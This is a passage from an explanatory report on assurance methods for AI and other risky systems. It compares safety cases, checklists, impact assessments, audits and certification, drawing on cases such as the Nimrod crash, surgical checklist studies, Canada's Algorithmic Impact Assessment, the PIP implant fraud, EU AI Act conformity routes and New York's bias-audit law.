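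This argument stops working as models improve. OpenAI could hardly have used it for GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity. Developers then have to argue that their safeguards will work or that the model is trustworthy, and they have much less experience testing those claims.

The EU's Code of Practice already includes a similar provision for the model report. But ALARP works best where good practice is established and failure rates are roughly known. Oil companies have long experience of how pipes corrode, whereas nobody has comparable records of how often a frontier model's safeguards fail against a determined attacker. An assessor would therefore have little to compare the developer's estimate with. A safety case could still be useful for showing which claims lack good evidence, as long as someone has the power to delay the release in response.

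### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturer had finished a safety case for the Nimrod about 18 months earlier.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The actual safety case took nearly four years to prepare and cost over £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they produced documents to confirm this and paid too little attention to what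 could destroy it.

Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, described how this happened in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Forty per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with when officials signed the case off during a slide presentation. The Review found that the independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had supported the work without reading the manufacturer's reports.

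Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Many were long and obscure, and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The consultants who wrote them might never have seen the equipment. Cullen had heard a similar complaint in his later inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where one witness said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

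### Looking for reasons to doubt

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", so that their authors would try to manage risks instead of assuming safety. He said they should be short and easy to understand, and that the armed forces should write them with the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also warned that diagrams of claims and evidence, some of them yards long, can make a weak argument look convincing. The British government created a military aviation authority in response to the Review, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). Nuclear inspectors also learned from the Review. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide to assessing them, has an appendix on the Nimrod's shortcomings.

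Other proposals deal more directly with confirmation bias. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. In a related method, analysts list reasons why each claim might be false, called *defeaters*, and then look for evidence to confirm or rule out each one.

For the shuttle, a reviewer might write that wet leaves could make the road more slippery than it was in the brake tests, reducing the deceleration from 2.5 to 2 metres per second squared. The shuttle would then need 14.1 metres to stop from full speed, but it can reliably detect a pedestrian from only 12 metres away. The company could limit the speed to 20 kilometres per hour in autumn, which would shorten the stopping distance to 9.4 metres. A reviewer trying to confirm the original claim might have repeated the wet-road test without considering leaves.

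The Nimrod safety case also had a nominally independent adviser, so a reviewer needs enough time, knowledge and access to find such problems, and enough authority to delay approval. The people who wrote the Nimrod case knew too little about how the aircraft was flown and maintained, and Haddon-Cave's remedy was for the armed forces to write their safety cases in-house. An AI developer's staff already know the model better than anyone, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Writing the case in-house would not address that conflict of interest, so outside challenge matters more for AI.

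### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

The most detailed early evidence comes from HSE's 1995 evaluation of 13 installations whose safety cases estimated risk before and after planned improvements. Expected deaths fell by about 70 per cent, from 4 to 1.19 a year. These figures are the operators' own calculations, not counts of accidents. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction, and operators also had commercial reasons for the work on them. HSE thought it very unlikely that the safety case regulations were the only cause of the reduction.

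Surveys for the same evaluation had similar limits. Of 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. About 72 per cent of workers felt more confident that somebody was managing the risks, but confidence is weak evidence of safety, as the Nimrod accident showed. HSE estimated the industry's costs up to the end of 1995 at £1.2–1.4 billion.

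Later reviews did not find much more evidence. Sujan et al. (2016), who compared six British industries, cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective as a regulatory tool. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, point out that supporters have relied on theory and plausible, common-sense arguments. All three work at the University of York, a centre of research on the method.

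Accident statistics may never show whether safety cases prevent the worst disasters. If one occurs every 20 years on average, there is a 37 per cent chance of 20 years without one even if nothing has improved. It would take about 60 years without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen, and by then many other changes in the industry could explain the fall. HSE's notes to operators are more direct evidence because they record faults that assessors found in particular safety cases and operators then corrected. The notes can't show how many accidents these corrections prevented, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from a regulator who reads the case and can refuse it.

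## Checklists: how they are built and when they work

A checklist is usually much quicker to complete than a safety case, but the word covers two different kinds of document. A *crew checklist* is a short list a team runs through at a moment of danger, such as just before take-off or the first cut of an operation. A *compliance questionnaire* is a long form an organisation fills in to show that it has met its duties. The Commission's checklist for Measure 8.1 and UL 4600's topic lists are closer to questionnaires. Most checklists for AI are questionnaires, but the evidence that checklists save lives comes from crew checklists.

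### The cockpit

On 30 October 1935 Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, crashed on take-off at Wright Field in Ohio, killing two of the crew. According to the official findings, reproduced in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*, the pilot could not control the aircraft because the rudder and elevator had been locked. The findings ruled out structural or engine failure.

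Pilots lock these surfaces on the ground so that wind can't damage them. Earlier aircraft used wooden locks with red streamers, which were hard to miss, but the Model 299's locks were internal. According to a survivor's account in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*, neither of the two pilots had released them. The crew was very experienced but forgot this simple step. *The Checklist*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts how the accident led to the pilot's checklist.

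*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a report for NASA, compares the two main ways to use a checklist. With a *do-list*, a pilot reads an item, carries it out and moves to the next. With *challenge and response*, the crew first set up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then reads out each item, and the other looks at the control and states its position. If the crew forget a step during setup, they can catch it when the list is read, whereas a pilot who skips a line of a do-list also skips the step. Do-lists still suit rare emergencies, because few people could remember the steps in order.

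The report's design rules include:

- answer with the actual setting, such as "flaps 15", and not just "set" or "checked";
- put the most critical items near the start, before an interruption is likely;
- split a long list into short ones for each stage of the flight;
- order the items to follow the layout of the cockpit;
- repeat items that may change, such as settings that depend on the runway;
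- finish by announcing that the list is complete.

Two American accidents show the limits of a good checklist. In August 1987 the crew of Northwest Airlines flight 255 left Detroit without running the taxi checklist or extending the flaps, and 156 people died. A year later, the crew of Delta flight 1141 ran their checklist at Dallas–Fort Worth. When one of them read out "flaps", another answered with the correct setting, but the flaps were up, and 14 people died. The answer stated the setting, as the design rule requires, but the pilot had apparently recited the expected number without looking.

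### The operating theatre

The World Health Organization (WHO) adapted the crew checklist for surgery. Its list has 19 items, divided between three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the theatre. The team confirm aloud who the patient is, where they will cut and whether the patient has had antibiotics, among other things.

Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate fell from 11 to 7 per cent. The share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34 to 57 per cent.

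A before-and-after study of this kind shows that outcomes improved after hospitals introduced the checklist, but it doesn't show that the checklist caused the improvement. There were no comparison hospitals, so other improvements during the same months could account for part of the change. Staff also knew that researchers were watching, and the hospitals had agreed to take part.

Ontario provided a much larger test when it began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists in 2010. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after. The death rate, adjusted for differences between patients, fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

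The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. The list may therefore have prevented some deaths in Ontario, but the data rule out anything like the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found. This study was also a before-and-after comparison without a control group. Its strength is that it covered nearly every kind of hospital in the province rather than a few volunteers. Its main weakness is that hospitals reported their own compliance, which was above 90 per cent almost everywhere, and nobody observed how teams used the list.

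Reported compliance can far exceed actual compliance. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed that teams always completed the items due before the incision. The teams properly carried out an average of about four of the 13 items and never completed all of them. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher, argued in a commentary on the Ontario study that the checklist had probably failed there because teams did not really use it.

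Later studies fit this explanation. In Norway, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the list to five surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order, with training. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. The random order makes it less likely than in the earlier studies that a general improvement in care caused the fall. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

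South Carolina offered hospitals a long programme in which teams adapted the checklist, tried it on a small scale and received coaching. Haynes and colleagues (2017) found that deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent between 2010 and 2013 at the 14 hospitals that finished the programme. At the state's other 44 hospitals, the rate rose from 3.50 to 3.71 per cent. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after study, but the hospitals that finished may have been better managed anyway.

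The studies suggest that a surgical checklist can reduce harm if the team use it to check things and talk to each other. Requiring hospitals to use one and relying on self-reported compliance seems to achieve much less. How the checklist is introduced could plausibly explain the difference, but this has not been established because no study has randomly assigned hospitals to a mandate or a coaching programme.

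### Checklists for AI

The *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) turns seven ethical requirements, such as human oversight, privacy and accountability, into a questionnaire for firms to assess themselves. One question is whether the firm has taken measures to ensure that its data are up to date, complete and representative of the setting in which it will use the system. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission set up, wrote the list after trying out an earlier version with over 350 stakeholders.

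A team could learn a lot by discussing that question, but an outsider would learn almost nothing from a "yes". The list has no pass mark, and the firm doesn't have to show its answers to anyone. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence also has a web version of the list, which was still online in June 2026. Completing it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio and colleagues (2020) interviewed 48 AI practitioners, the people who would have to use such checklists, and ran workshops in which participants helped to design one on fairness. Fairness work at their companies was often informal and depended on a few committed individuals, who hoped that an official checklist would give them grounds to ask for time. Participants wanted items that fitted the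 existing stages of a project and prompted discussion. They feared that yes-or-no items would reduce hard questions to a formality, particularly if managers rewarded only fast releases. The study shows what practitioners thought would be usable, but it did not test whether the checklist made any product fairer.

In a later experiment, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), 38 university students played roles such as product manager and completed one of three real questionnaires, from the US government, the Canadian government or Microsoft, for an imaginary generative AI product. The exercise changed how risky they thought such systems were and how much responsibility they assigned to AI experts. They also criticised the questionnaires' format and content. Students with no product to sell may take a form more seriously than a team with a deadline, so the results are weak evidence about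 behaviour inside companies.

Developers could also use crew checklists. Just before releasing a new version of the hiring software, for example, two engineers could confirm the ID numbers of the version that passed its tests and the version about to go live, the name of the person on call, and the time of the last successful drill in restoring the old version. They could look up each answer on the spot. The checklist would catch a slip like the locked elevator, but it would not help the firm decide whether a five-point gap between men and women is acceptable.

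### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's checklist goes further than the EU's because the answers have legal consequences. Federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit. The current form has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77, according to the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the rest of the government.

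The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, put the system at one of four levels: up to 25 per cent is Level I, up to 50 is Level II, up to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it may first deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The level then determines some of the department's duties. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists these, among others:

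| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least two experts | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human decides | A human decides |
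| Explanation | General description online | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At Levels II to IV, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. Other duties apply at every level, including testing for bias before launch and telling people how they can challenge a decision.

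Two forms published by Employment and Social Development Canada show how the scoring works. The department used machine learning to sort requests to recalculate past unemployment benefits. The model predicted whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department could close the "no change" cases and send the rest to officers. The earlier form, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covered a one-off exercise to clear a backlog. The later form covered a similar model for the continuing workload.

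| Subject of the questions | Earlier form | Later form |
|---|---|---|
| Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation | Yes: 3 | No: 0 |
| Consequence of not using the system | No such question | Slower service: 2 |
| Type of decision | Social assistance: 1 | Social assistance: 1 |
| Role of the system | Replaces a human decision: 3 | Supports an officer: 2 |
| Reversibility and duration of effects | Reversible, brief: 2 | Reversible, brief: 2 |
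| Effects on people and the environment | Little to none: 4 | Little to none: 5 |
| Personal information and sources of data | 14 | 14 |
| Connection to other IT systems | No: 0 | Yes: 4 |
| **Risk score** | **27** | **30** |
| **Level** | **II** | **I** |

The later system scored more points but got a lower level, because the maximum had risen. An older page from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives a maximum of 126 points, which appears to have applied to the later form. The later system's 30 points are 24 per cent of that, just inside Level I. The department had 29 of the 46 mitigation points, or 63 per cent, so it got no deduction.

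If the department had answered "yes" again on public scrutiny, and the answer was still worth three points, the score would have been 33, or 26 per cent. That would have put the system at Level II, and the department would have needed an expert review and a public notice. The form did not require a reason for either answer, so a reader can't tell whether scrutiny of unemployment benefits had declined.

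Eighteen of the later form's 30 points came from questions about data and IT connections. Only five came from the ratings of harm to people and the environment, all of which were set to the lowest level. On the earlier form, the department estimated that people whose claims the model wrongly marked "no change" would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. It rated this as "little to no impact" on people's economic interests, though the loss might matter more to someone who had recently lost a job. If the department closed 100,000 claims and underpaid 5,000 people by the average amount, they would lose $4.5 million in total. On the later form, the department kept the rating but left out the dollar figures.

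The deduction for mitigation can matter even more. Under the current maximum score, a system with 90 risk points is at 53 per cent, or Level III, where the 2023 text requires a human to make the final decision. With enough mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system may make the final decision without a human. A recent model for approving routine extensions of study permits scored 58 for risk and 69 for mitigation, according to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025). It qualified for the deduction, but under the current maximum it would be at Level II with or without it.

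The Secretariat amended the directive and the form on 24 June 2025 to add more detailed questions and more accountability for senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. *SCITUS* (2026) reports that departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into line. The government has also used the published forms, along with other records, to build an early version of a public register of its AI systems, so any mistake in a form could carry over into the register.

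### What a "yes" can verify

A yes-or-no item works well when the answer is a fact that a second person can check immediately, such as whether the flaps are down. Many items on the Canadian form were instead about whether a procedure existed. The employment department earned two points for having documented processes to test its data for bias. It would have earned the same points if nobody had run the tests, or if they had revealed a serious problem. It also stated that this information was not public, so outsiders could not check it.

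Departments can lower their scores without lying. They can read a vague term such as "intense public scrutiny" narrowly, describe a system that closes cases as one that "supports an officer", or write more procedures to earn the deduction. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions it gives a department that hasn't investigated a risk the same score as one that has ruled it out.

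The obvious remedy is to ask for evidence. The employment department's staff already made random checks of claims that the model had marked "no change", so a better item than "Do you have a process?" would be "How many of these claims did officers recheck last quarter, and how many were wrong?" A department could still choose an easy sample, but it would have to produce two numbers that a reviewer could compare with the case files. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023), however, examined the technical criteria in the Canadian directive and another public-sector checklist, and found that some need new technical methods or help from other disciplines to verify.

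The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) now requires a department that describes its data as representative to explain how it assessed this, and one that is unsure to explain why. The question about public scrutiny still takes only a yes or no answer.

Written explanations help only if somebody reads them. The employment department's later form already had boxes for explaining its ratings. The department used the same paragraph to explain why the effects would be brief and why there would be little impact on rights, equality or privacy. That paragraph said that reducing the backlog would let officers concentrate on important cases, which addressed none of these points, but the department published the form anyway.

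Naming a decision-maker on the form gives at least one person a reason to read the answers. The revised form includes the name of the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, and departments must now approve their assessments as well as complete them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also proposed that this person approve a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. An official who has signed a form can't easily blame a junior analyst for it later. But the assistant deputy minister also runs the programme that would use the system, and may prefer a low score for the same reasons as the team.

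Reviewers from outside the programme have less at stake. Data scientists from Canada's foreign ministry checked both a work permit model and the immigration department's answers about it, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that only systems at Levels II to IV must have such a review. A department that scores its system too low can therefore avoid the review most likely to find the mistake. The Secretariat could reduce this problem fairly cheaply by having outside experts check a random sample of Level I forms, starting with those a few points below the threshold.

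## Audits and certification: who checks, and what they look at

In an *audit*, someone who took no part in the work compares it with written criteria. *Certification* is a formal statement that a firm or product met those criteria, usually from a body the firm has hired. Both should provide a reviewer with no stake in the result, which Canada's Level I forms lack. In practice, the firm often chooses and pays the reviewer, who may see only part of what matters.

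### From scope to surveillance visit

Suppose the firm that sells the ranking software asks a certification body to audit its quality management system against EN 18286. The firm and the certification body first agree on the *scope*, which might include the ranking software but leave out a video-interview product that another team sells. A customer who sees only the certificate's logo could easily miss that omission. The firm and the certification body also agree on the *criteria*, which here are the "shall" clauses of the standard and the firm's own procedures.

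The auditor reads the documents before the main visit, because checking whether staff follow a procedure requires a written procedure to check against. During the visit, the auditor interviews staff and samples the records. Suppose the firm released 60 versions in the past year, its procedure requires a signed test report for each, and six reports are missing. An auditor who picks eight versions at random has a 41 per cent chance of finding no missing reports. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to check 23 versions.

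The auditor may also ask an engineer to repeat a test, for example to see whether the gap between men and women is again 3.6 percentage points. Many audits of management systems, however, only check that the firm ran the test and acted on the result.

Each finding cites a clause and the evidence. One missing report might be a minor nonconformity, while stopping testing altogether would be a major one and would block the certificate. The firm then has to correct the cause as well as the record, for example by writing the missing report and changing the release software so that it rejects any version without one. Once the auditor has accepted the corrections, someone else at the certification body decides whether to issue the certificate. Certificates for management systems usually last three years, with a surveillance visit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal.

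### Auditing the firm and testing the product

This certificate covers the firm's procedures, so the firm could follow all of them and still sell software that ranks women too low, because it set a lenient limit on bias or tested the software on applicants unlike a particular customer's.

A test of the software would be more likely to reveal that, but the result applies only to the version and data tested. A customer could not learn from it whether the firm will test next month's version, or whether anyone reads the complaints. A firm can also design a product to perform better in tests than in normal use, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

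In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues at Germany's national accreditation body argue that assessors need to check both the AI system and the firm's procedures. They consider a one-time inspection inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, so the assessor also has to know how the firm handles changes and surprises. They also want continued surveillance, because it becomes clear only over time whether the firm really follows its procedures.

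### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants worldwide. In 1997 it hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, or outside assessor. PIP's files described a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. Staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits and showed the auditors records for the approved gel. The auditors did not examine the company's purchasing records or have any implants tested. Either check might have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

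French inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women had PIP implants. A British review in 2012 found that they were two to six times as likely to rupture as other implants, though it found no evidence that the gel was toxic. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

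The certifier's legal position was less clear. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. Auditors could therefore miss a fraud of this size without necessarily breaking the rules, although a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

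In 2013 the European Commission tightened the supervision of notified bodies and recommended unannounced visits. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers at least once a year, make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and test samples of the product. For the riskiest devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material a manufacturer bought or made match the number of devices it produced. As a general rule, a lead auditor may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body.

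The equivalent fraud with software would be to have one version assessed and sell another. An auditor can detect this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the customer's version with that of the version in the technical file. If the software runs only on the provider's servers, the auditor needs access to them, and it helps if the check is unannounced.

### Who assesses what under the AI Act

The AI Act uses notified bodies for only some high-risk systems. Under the other route, *internal control*, the provider assesses itself.

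| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III other than biometrics, such as hiring and education | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider fully applies cited standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, usually a notified body |

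Under internal control, the provider compares its quality management system with Article 17 and its technical file with the Act's other requirements. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. So no outsider would have to look at the ranking software's five-point limit before the first sale.

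A notified body reads the same file, but it can also ask for the training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and, as a last resort, demand access to the model. After approval, it audits the quality management system periodically. Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control has no equivalent to these audits.

Biometric providers cannot yet choose to assess themselves. To do so, they would have to apply standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and the Commission has cited only the standard on quality management.

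For AI inside regulated products, the legislators closed a gap like the one in the PIP case. The original Act let some assessors examine the AI system without examining the firm's quality management system. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have added a check of the quality system but removed the separate assessment of the technical file. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some products could then pass without anybody assessing the AI system itself. The text that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026 requires assessment of both the quality system and the technical file.

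Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even if a fault could cause serious harm, so the AI in them doesn't count as high-risk under the Act.

### Who checks the auditors

*Accreditation* is the process of checking certifiers. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, which assesses certifiers against international standards and continues to monitor them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems, ISO/IEC 17065 to those that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17025 to testing laboratories.

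Auditors need additional skills to certify a firm's management of AI, since even one with long experience of factories may never have seen a set of training data. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), therefore adds requirements for bodies that certify firms against ISO/IEC 42001. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), these include specific competence criteria for staff, because the market is new. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006*, 2025).

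Europe's accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065 for the AI Act's notified-body procedure, because the assessor has to judge a technical file as well as a management system. Meeting ISO/IEC 42006 does not automatically qualify a body to assess products under the Act.

A certifier needs more than accreditation to become a notified body. A national authority must also verify and designate it, then report this to the Commission and the other member states, according to *Notification*, by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur. The authority must specify which kinds of AI the body may assess, since a body that understands medical scanners may know little about face recognition. It does this using a list of codes that the 2026 amendments added.

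Probably very few notified bodies have been designated for AI so far, and there may be none. DEKRA, a German testing company, announced in March 2026 that the Dutch accreditation council had made it the first body accredited for biometric AI under the Act, but accreditation is only a step towards designation. Commenting on the political deal over the amendments in May, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, said designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and have them assess every AI medical device that needs it.

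The amendments let notified bodies that already work under the older product laws assess AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if authorities have checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The 18 months end about half a year before the rules for these products start to apply, so this temporary permission mainly helps manufacturers who want an early assessment. If many manufacturers wait, the newly designated bodies could face a rush in 2028.

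### New York's bias audits

New York City requires an audit that focuses almost entirely on results. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

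The main measure is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose a tool screened 1,500 applicants, with these results:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 500 | 160 | 32% | 1.00 |
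| White men | 600 | 180 | 30% | 0.94 |
| Black men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.94 |
| Black women | 200 | 44 | 22% | 0.69 |

When sex and race are analyzed separately, the ratio is 0.97 for women and 0.84 for Black applicants. Only the figures that combine sex and race show how badly Black women did. If the tool had selected eight more Black women, their ratio would have risen to 0.81, so the result for a small group can depend on a few decisions.

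Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 has no such threshold. The employer in the example could publish the 0.69 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though a rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination case.

Many tools give each applicant a score and do not select anyone. For these, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, showed that this measure can miss bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Imagine 100 men and 100 women, with 50 of each above the median. The impact ratio is exactly 1. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews the top 20, no woman gets an interview. (Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, a company that sells such audits.)

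The city's rules also let audits use data from other employers in some circumstances, so a tool that treats applicants equally across many firms could still do badly at one of them. Much of the rest is up to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability among the problems they had when building software for these audits.

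### Letting employers decide whether the law applies

These weaknesses matter less than the number of employers who publish nothing. In 2024 Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

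The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether that describes its own hiring, and it doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided or why.

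An employer that uses the ranking software could say that the recruiter makes every decision and the ranking is only one of several factors. Yet the firm's own trial found that recruiters rarely read past the first ten names, so the ranking was decisive for most applicants. An outsider can't tell this employer from one that uses no software, because neither publishes anything.

Employers also have reasons to interpret the definition narrowly. An audit costs money, and a low ratio could help someone sue the employer. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers who expected good results, which would make them a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

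The city's enforcement did little to change this calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

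The agency found it especially hard to identify violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a statement on the Comptroller's findings reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It had relied heavily on complaints, but applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

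More inspections would help, but inspectors would still have to work out which employers use a covered tool. The city could require every large employer to file a short statement saying whether it uses software to screen applicants and, if it considers the software exempt, why. An employer could still interpret the law in its favour, but it would have to do so in writing, and an inspector could compare the statement with what recruiters do.

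### When the audited firm pays

PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, and New York employers or their software suppliers usually hire the bias auditor. An auditor who reports problems may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Few regulators have tested a different arrangement, but the Indian state of Gujarat tested one for industrial pollution.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. As safeguards, an auditor could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But the average audit cost about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had never taken.

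Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The regulator's new rules for these plants had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year;
- independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements without warning;
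- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the difference came from the incentives rather than the auditors. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, and the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most.

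The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues expect them to work best together. For example, if a central fund pays the auditor but nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can still bribe the auditor. This is a reason to doubt the narrower remedies in common use, such as rotating auditors every few years. Gujarat already required rotation when 29 per cent of the readings were false.

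The results may not carry over fully to AI, because parts of an AI audit require judgment. A second engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again, and a second auditor could recalculate New York's impact ratios almost as easily. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether a firm's risk management is adequate. A regulator could still repeat the parts that have definite answers, such as whether the test records exist and whether the tested version is the one on sale.

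Regulators also have to act on what honest audits find. Gujarat's regulator punished the worst polluters severely when it had evidence, which probably explains why those plants cut their emissions most. New York employers have had much less to fear from a bad audit result.

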